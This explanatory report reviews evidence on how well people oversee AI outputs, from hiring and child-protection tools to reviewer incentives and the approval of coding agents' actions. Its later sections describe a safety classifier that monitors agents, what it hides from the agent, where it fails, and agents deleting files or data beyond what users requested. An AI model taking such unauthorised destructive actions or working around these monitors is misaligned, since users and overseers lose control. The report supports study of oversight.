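Many companies keep a person in the hiring process partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's research centre, presented in 2024, tested whether this works. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for a job adding up numbers or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done the sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

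Some professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as often as the others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led its users to discriminate against Italians.

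Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This matters for companies that use override rates as proof of oversight, because people who often overrule an AI for reasons unrelated to its bias will dilute the bias without removing it.

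The payment scheme rewarded picking good performers but not preventing discrimination, so the experiment tests what overseers do when fairness isn't specifically their job. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said that in their real work, too, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". This is a problem for the AI Act, because Article 14 relies on such oversight to protect people's rights.

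### When people make good output worse

Reviewers can also make good output worse by changing it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On writing and analysis tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with it averaged 4.34.

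Merali also had the graders mark the models' unaided work. The best models averaged more than 6, and grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Participants working with a model averaged about 4.35 whether it was weak or one of the strongest. They improved on the weaker models, which scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but did worse than the strongest models did alone.

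Merali concludes that people actively degraded the better drafts. That may be right, but the analysis compares average grades and doesn't track how individual drafts were edited. Some participants may have given the model only part of the task or written most of the answer themselves. The results do show that a better model didn't lead to better work from the people using it, even though they had a financial incentive to do well, with a grade of 5 or more doubling their pay.

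Beck and colleagues found a clearer case of people rejecting good output. One of their figures, for BlackBerry, was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can report emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants recognized that it was correct.

Older experiments point in a similar direction. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on content creation. The pair beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The systems in those studies are now old, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. But if the pattern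 still holds, reviewers will find it harder to add anything as models improve, unless they have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Workplaces where people corrected the system

Child-protection staff often have information that the model lacks. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that scored the risk to the children in each call from 1 to 20. A technical fault fed the tool wrong data, often zeros, so some of the scores the staff saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

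The staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to nearly 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and to about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices, as more than half of the families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range. Calls that belonged in the top risk group had about the same chance of an investigation however low the displayed score was.

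Staff did less well when the tool exaggerated the risk. The tool flagged the highest-scoring calls for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they could recognize mistaken flags to some extent but still investigated most of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since "mistaken" here means only that the tool would not have flagged the call if it had been working properly.

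Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured harm in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a US county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a risk score, which they were free to ignore. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

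The teams shifted their visits towards children who were in more danger but didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, so following the tool does not explain this result. Their notes suggest that having the score let them focus on what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate, using a simulation, that people with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself.

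Breast screening offers another way to count errors, because many missed cancers are found later. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI scored each scan for risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists based on that score, and marked suspicious areas. The final results, from nearly 106,000 women, appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

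Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). Doctors later found cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, so screening with AI was no worse on this measure, but not clearly better. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reports nearly equal false alarm rates of 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

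MASAI tested software and radiologists working together. Its results don't show how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong, and some of the gain may have come from the AI correcting the radiologists. The Pennsylvania accident is therefore better evidence of whether a company can trust its reviewers to catch a faulty system.

### Workplaces where review failed

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's PxDx system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and passed the mismatches to the doctors, who could reject them in batches.

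PxDx was a simple matching program, not a language model. Cigna disputed the report, saying the system sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care, because the patients had already been treated. Cigna has not published how many of the denials were wrong, so nobody can calculate what share of the errors the doctors caught. But no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would rarely have heard about their mistakes.

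In 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000, on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its staff had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said that its substance and recommendations had not changed.

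An invented reference is one of the easiest AI errors to detect, because anyone can search for the title. Deloitte has not explained publicly who read the draft or what they checked. Perhaps nobody was assigned to check the references, or whoever was assigned only skimmed them. The client also missed the errors.

### What the successful reviewers had

Some of these reviewers did better than others partly because they had information that did not come from the AI, time to use it, the expertise to understand it, and freedom to disagree.

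| Reviewers | Independent information | Time | Expertise | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania hotline staff | The call itself and the county's records | Enough to look at the records | Had done the job before the tool arrived | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| Child-protection teams in the trial | The allegation, family records and colleagues' knowledge | Minutes per family | Social workers led by a supervisor | Complete |
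| Swedish radiologists | The scan | More per scan, if they kept the hours saved | Specialists | They read the scans themselves |
| Cigna's doctors | Patient files that they had no time to open | 1.2 seconds | Qualified doctors | On paper |
| Deloitte's staff | Any library catalogue | Not known | Professional consultants | Probably |

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that independent information mattered most in Pennsylvania. When the fault removed a family's history from the tool's calculation, staff could still read that history in the county's database. The researchers also wonder whether employees who start after a tool arrives will be as good at spotting its mistakes, since they will never have practised judging the records without a score.

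The experiments allow a rough check on this explanation, since each left out something different. Recchia's freelancers had time, freedom and internet access but no expertise, and their research did not improve on the AI. Gaudeul's professionals had expertise and freedom but saw only the facts the AI had used, so they had little basis for spotting a bad recommendation. Beck's participants had the table and the rules, and did well except when a question required them to understand the rules.

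The Greek teachers' results are harder to explain, because they had the marked answers, the training and complete freedom to change the grade, yet they left about half of the error in place when the grade was too harsh. The four conditions may therefore be necessary for good review but not sufficient. Deloitte's staff probably had most of them too. A company that provides all four still has to make someone responsible for using them.

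The successes and failures also differ in who gained from a mistake. A county gains nothing by leaving a child in danger, whereas an insurer keeps the money when a wrong denial stands. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews may have suited the company rather than being a design failure. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of this incentive from the effects of how much time and information reviewers had.

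### What planted errors leave out

The experiments contained far more errors than most companies would tolerate. Goulas and colleagues showed the teachers only wrong grades, 25% of the answers in Recchia's study were wrong, and four of the seven figures that Beck scored were wrong. By comparison, 4% of decisions in the refund example are wrong.

Which reviewers are most accurate can depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and rejects 30% of correct answers, while a trusting colleague catches 65% and rejects 20%. With Beck's mix of right and wrong figures, the sceptic makes the right decision 73% of the time and the colleague 71%. If only 4% of answers are wrong, the colleague is right 79% of the time and the sceptic 70%. Beck's finding that people who dislike AI are more accurate might therefore not hold in a workplace where the AI is nearly always right.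 The company might still prefer the sceptic if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

The experiments were also short. A teacher checked one exercise, and Beck's participants looked at ten tables, so neither study can show what happens to a reviewer's attention after six months of approving refunds. This probably makes reviewers look better than they would be at work. The experiments may also make reviewers look worse, because nobody's grade or benefits were at stake. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that people may behave differently when the abuse allegation in front of them is real. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

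Researchers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Beck and colleagues reduced this problem by copying their errors from real models, and Goulas and colleagues by checking theirs against ChatGPT's mistakes, but those models are now old. Workplace records contain real errors, but usually only the ones that somebody eventually noticed. Allegheny County was unusual because researchers could recalculate the scores afterwards, including those that no one had questioned, and because the county let them publish what they found.

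## Why reviewers miss errors, and what raises the detection rate

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. She stops 70 errors and lets 30 through. She also rejects 495 correct outputs, so only 70 of her 565 rejections, or 12%, are real errors. The table compares this with a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes, assuming both her rates stay the same.

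| | 1% of outputs wrong | 0.1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 10,000 outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 70 | 7 |
| Errors she misses | 30 | 3 |
| Correct outputs she rejects | 495 | About 500 |
| Share of her rejections that are real errors | 12% | 1.4% |

Fewer errors get through with the better system, but the reviewer's job becomes more discouraging. About one in eight of her objections used to be right, compared with one in 72 now. Scoring reviewers by their share of right decisions would make this worse, because even at the 1% error rate she scores about 95%, while a colleague who approves everything unread scores 99%.

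Reviewers may reasonably relax somewhat as a system improves. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer raises about seven false alarms for every error she catches, so her checking is worthwhile (leaving aside her wages) only if a missed error is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1%, it has to be 71 times as bad. A retailer might sensibly stop checking small refunds at that point, but a chemical plant could not stop checking its software's advice, because a toxic leak does the same damage however rarely that advice is wrong.

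### Why people miss rare errors

The table is optimistic, because the reviewer's detection rate would probably fall after the upgrade. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags or tumours in scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets were rare and searches in which they appeared about half the time. Making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or higher.

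People in these studies wanted more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport screeners showed the same shift as novices. Participants' ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably decline. The smaller studies found the largest shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average. Checking a written refund decision also differs from searching a picture, although the arithmetic of rare errors is the same in both jobs.

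Telling people after each case whether they were right made the shift larger. When almost every case is harmless, that feedback mostly confirms there was nothing to find.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of cases. Both explanations may be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If reviewers demand too much evidence, the company needs to change how often they expect to find an error, whereas shorter sessions might help more if their minds wander.

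### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Reviewers may also check less because they gain too little from it. As AI makes fewer mistakes, a company has to pay more to keep people checking carefully, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, the company may then rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

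Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI gets an output wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *c(e)*, and catches an error with probability *q(e)*. The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*). Her employer can learn whether outputs are correct but cannot see her effort.

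Take the simple case in which *q(e)* = *e*, *c(e)* = *e*²/2, and the employer pays a reward *R* for each correct output. The reviewer chooses the effort that maximises

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort earns the reviewer *Rp* per unit and costs her *e* per unit, so she stops at *e* = *Rp*. To catch half the errors, which takes an effort of 0.5, the employer must set *R* at 50 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time and at 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. That effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in the same units. Nearly all the money pays for checking outputs that the AI got right.

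Yin and colleagues show that when pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Under any formula that bases pay only on which outputs were correct, the payment must still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero. This result covers bonuses for a perfect month, rewards for agreeing with colleagues, and random spot checks, since most of the outputs an inspector picks at random will be ones the AI got right.

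But the growth could be much slower under the more complicated rules. Their proven minimum rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so for a risk-neutral reviewer, that minimum rises by half rather than tenfold when *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%.

The result also depends on the reviewer's pay never falling below zero. If the employer could fine her 50 for each error she let through, she would make the same effort of 0.5 at the 1% error rate. A fee of 0.375 per output would then cover her expected fines and her effort. Few employers can fine staff like this, but the threat of dismissal has a similar effect. People also don't work only for money. The Pennsylvania hotline staff corrected a faulty risk score without a bonus for doing so, probably because they cared what happened to the children.

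### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for correcting planted errors instead of for ordinary accuracy. The employer mixes in sentinel tasks, which are outputs it has deliberately made wrong and knows the right answers to, and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If a share *ρ* of the tasks are sentinels and the bonus is *b*, each unit of extra effort earns the reviewer *ρb*, so in the simple case she chooses effort *e* = *ρb*. With a sentinel rate of 5% and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.5 however rarely the AI makes a mistake. The expected bonus is 0.25 per output, compared with nearly 50 under the accuracy scheme at a 1% error rate.

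This works only if reviewers cannot spot the sentinels. A reviewer who recognised them could work hard on those 5% and approve everything else. The employer can make sentinels in large numbers by altering the AI's output, but they may look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that people caught in the past, which look natural but leave out the kinds of error that nobody has ever noticed.

The model makes other assumptions that a company would need to check. It assumes that reviewers are identical and know the sentinel rate, and it leaves out false alarms. In the model, a reviewer earns a bonus on a sentinel only by supplying the right answer, but many real review screens offer only "approve" and "reject". A reviewer using one of those screens could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the company would have to deduct something for false alarms. It would also need a reliable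 way to stop planted errors from taking effect, or the retailer would pay out the fake refunds it had planted.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations, so the evidence on real people comes from psychology. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter among similar ones and added trials that always contained a target. In an experiment with 81 students, the share of targets found in ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%.

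Most of the gain came from targets that resembled the planted ones. The students were looking for a T or an O, and one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A retailer that plants only wrong refund amounts should not expect its staff to notice more misreadings of the refund policy.

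Students who learned afterwards where the planted targets were did better than those who didn't. This seems to conflict with the finding that feedback makes people miss more, but that finding concerns feedback on ordinary cases, from which people mostly learn that nothing was wrong. Feedback on planted errors reminds them that errors exist.

Airports already use this method. Software inserts an image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately shows her that the image was planted. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates in airports with the system than in those without it, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is.

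Planted errors may also make people more suspicious of correct work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked 290 users of a medical labelling app to identify cancerous blood cells. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback only on those. When half of the known images were cancerous, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Becker's study probably didn't show this effect because its letters were too easy to tell apart.

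### When output grows faster than reviewers' hours

Bonuses and planted errors can't help a reviewer who has no time to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the time limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the time reviewers have. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some outputs or spend less time on each.

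In the refund example, one reviewer has 167 hours a month for 1,000 refunds, or ten minutes each. If 4% of refunds are wrong and she catches 75% of those, she misses 10 errors. If the volume grows fivefold and the retailer hires nobody, she has two minutes per refund and her detection rate falls to 25%. She then misses 150 of the 200 errors, 15 times as many as before. At that pace, the chatbot's error rate would have to fall from 4% to below 0.3% for her to miss only 10 again.

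Hiring more reviewers delays overload less than managers might expect. If the volume of reviews grows by 30% a year, it reaches five times its starting level in about six years, and Naito calculates that doubling review capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth works better, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before reviewers fall behind.

Naito's model is theoretical, and its figures don't come from any particular organisation. Evidence from patent offices gives some support to its main assumption about time. When promotion gives patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. However, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people spent checking and their accuracy, although slower participants did better after the researchers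 adjusted for other differences.

Overload is hardest to prevent where anyone can submit work. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company usually has more control over how much work its reviewers receive. The retailer, for example, can keep its chatbot from handling new kinds of refund until the reviewers have enough hours to check them.

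### Making it easier to object

Beck's participants rejected more figures, both correct and incorrect, when they didn't have to type in a correction. A one-click reject button therefore makes sense mainly where a missed error does much more harm than a needless delay. A company that also uses sentinel tasks could let reviewers hold an output with one click and then ask them for the correction, so that they can't earn bonuses by clicking every time.

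In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion between researchers, Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. Yin's model supports this up to a point. If a better screen makes effort half as burdensome, the reviewer in the simple case puts in twice as much effort for the same pay. But if the AI's error rate then falls to a tenth of what it was, her effort drops to a fifth of its level before the better screen.

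Reviewers could also estimate how likely an output is to be wrong instead of approving or rejecting it. This would help if the rarity of errors mainly changes how much evidence people demand before calling something an error, because the company could then set that threshold itself. Epping and colleagues tried this with the blood cells. When 20% of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, a majority vote of nine people answering yes or no missed about 28% of cancerous cells, while nine people giving probabilities missed fewer.

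The largest improvement came from using the images with known answers to adjust the probabilities. People were consistently too cautious. In one set of labels, groups gave some images a 29% to 43% chance of being cancerous, and about three-quarters of those images were. Correcting the group averages for this reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting each person's answers but not the group average left the miss rate at around 55%, so a company would need to test the adjustment before relying on it. Few companies will pay nine people to check a refund, but some might do so for a decision that could seriously injure someone.

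### Choosing reviewers and adding second readers

A company might try to pick better reviewers. Beck found that people who dislike AI catch more errors, but they also reject more correct work, so dislike of AI is a poor selection criterion. Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Scores on planted errors would be a more direct test, but collecting enough of them takes time. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average could easily score anywhere from 57% to 83% on 50 planted ones.

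Second readers help less when rarity affects all of them in the same way. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells, only 10% of which were cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among larger groups missed even more. If each person is right with probability *r*, a majority of three is right with probability *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*), which is lower than *r* whenever *r* is below one half. In less extreme conditions, where most people were right, larger groups did better.

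The company could instead let either of two readers block an output. If each reader independently missed 51.1% of errors, both would miss about 26% of them. But two readers who each wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs would together block nearly 10%. Becker and colleagues write that using two searchers reduced the effect of rare targets in some experiments but not in others.

### Sending only some cases to people

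A company can also let the AI decide the easy cases and give people the uncertain ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with online participants who judged whether statements were true or false. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers first measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, and used this to predict how well different ways of dividing the work would perform. They then tried five of these in a second round, and their predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

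When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were right less often than the AI alone, because they gave too much weight to their own opinion. They also put less effort into these cases, but this did little harm. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases added almost nothing.

These results also weaken the case for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, another popular remedy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that even the best possible combination of people's estimates and the AI's would be barely more accurate than the arrangement that divided the cases. Recchia's freelancers gave their own opinion first on every question and were still no more accurate than the AI. That study had no group that skipped the first opinion, so the step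 may have helped a little. It could also be worth keeping because it gives staff practice at judging cases without the AI.

The benefit of involving people may shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. But their participants were ordinary internet users checking facts, not specialists such as social workers, who have their own knowledge of a case.

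Sending the reviewer only the outputs the AI is least confident about makes errors more common among the cases she sees, but she never sees the errors in the rest. Suppose the 1,000 least confident of the 10,000 outputs contain 60 of the 100 errors, so 40 never reach her. With ten times as long for each output, she catches 90% of the 60, or 54. She caught 70 when she reviewed everything, so the smaller queue is better only if it contains at least 78 of the errors. Whether it does depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its mistakes, and in Yorke's experiment a small change to the instructions nearly emptied the review queue.

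The error rate also affects how thoroughly to check each case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model checked another's drafts against company accounts. Looking up one line took 3 minutes, and a missed error meant 10 hours of lost time. Nine lookups took 27 minutes and caught every planted error, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the errors and would save time above an error rate of about 1.6%. Each test used only 25 faulty drafts, and human reviewers may show a different pattern, but a company could do the same calculation with its own costs and detection rates.

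### Measuring the review before launch

A company can't tell whether any of these remedies is enough unless it knows how often its reviewers get cases right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, make that rate part of the decision to launch. Their method, READY, calculates the reliability of the AI and its reviewers together:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

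Here *c* is the share of outputs that the company accepts without review, *a* is the accuracy of those outputs, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose the retailer wants 98% of refund decisions to be right. It accepts 70% of them without review, and 99% of those are right. Its reviewers must then get 95.7% of the remaining cases right. If they manage only 90%, overall reliability is 96.3%, below the target.

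The company uses one set of cases to choose which outputs need review, then tests that rule, unchanged, on new cases. To pass, the system must score high enough that chance is unlikely to explain the result. With a target of 98% and the usual 95% confidence, the retailer would need about 149 new cases even if the chatbot and reviewers made no mistakes.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems that answered audit questions about patients' records, using 750 cases. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that compared only the accuracy scores would have missed a difference of nearly 100 reviews in every 1,000 cases.

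The clinical study assumed a success rate for the human reviewers instead of measuring it. READY allows this, and it can report the lowest success rate at which the system would still pass. The company can then test whether its reviewers reach that rate, but it can also launch on the assumption and never check, as the managers did with the CV tool. Any test should use the cases that the rule sends to reviewers, because those are probably harder than average. If the company changes the rule after seeing the results, it needs to test again on new cases.

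## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that runs commands, moves files or sends payments can do damage before there is any finished work to review. A person supervising an agent approves or denies individual actions through permission prompts, and may answer dozens of them in an afternoon while working on something else. Most of the actions are harmless, but a few, such as deleting a database that has no backup, are irreversible, and the prompts for those may look much like the others.

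Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were early and heavy users of agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other programmers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

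Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The participants were volunteers reporting their own habits, so those who think more about security may simply be more willing to admit lapses.

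Approval prompts can make it hard for users to see what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves everything inside it.

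*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's actions, proposes that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also warns that repeated approval may come from tiredness or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. A company that loosens an agent's permissions because its staff always click "yes" could be misreading their approvals.

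### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous actions people approve, which surveys can't show, Anthropic planted some in the August 2026 study behind its new default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

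The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier that replaces the prompts in auto mode, Claude Code's new default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

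| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A company that kept permission prompts as a second layer behind the classifier would gain very little, at least with reviewers like these.

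Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in everyday use, and many avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a classifier, many users would therefore realistically have no check at all.

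Anthropic then looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

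### How much of the result holds up

The study deserves scrutiny because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, which would make approving everything a sensible way to finish the job. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. Carelessness among paid testers seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

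The classifier's 89% is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor repeated the same 20 commands, the study tested the classifier on 20 commands, not 1,053. The comparison also lacks a false alarm rate, because it counted only dangerous commands.

Each tester saw one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant it. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. This difference, rather than fatigue, could explain some of the fall from 17% to 5%.

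The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the sessions. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

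The study with planted commands shows only that people who answer a long run of prompts miss most of the plainly dangerous commands, and that a classifier misses far fewer. It did not compare the classifier with an engineer checking a single change to a live system, where Anthropic still recommends human review. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

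### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check because neither action changes anything. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can reverse those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, unless the user has already allowed that specific kind of action.

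The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, this stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reviews anything the first flags, reasoning before it decides, and reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4%. It also lets more bad actions through. In 52 real cases Anthropic had collected where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, the share the classifier missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

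The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job identified only by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

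More than 20 standard rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, switching off security logs and skipping a required review. A company can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts. The classifier then judges whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated a vague request, or an earlier approval of something similar, as consent.

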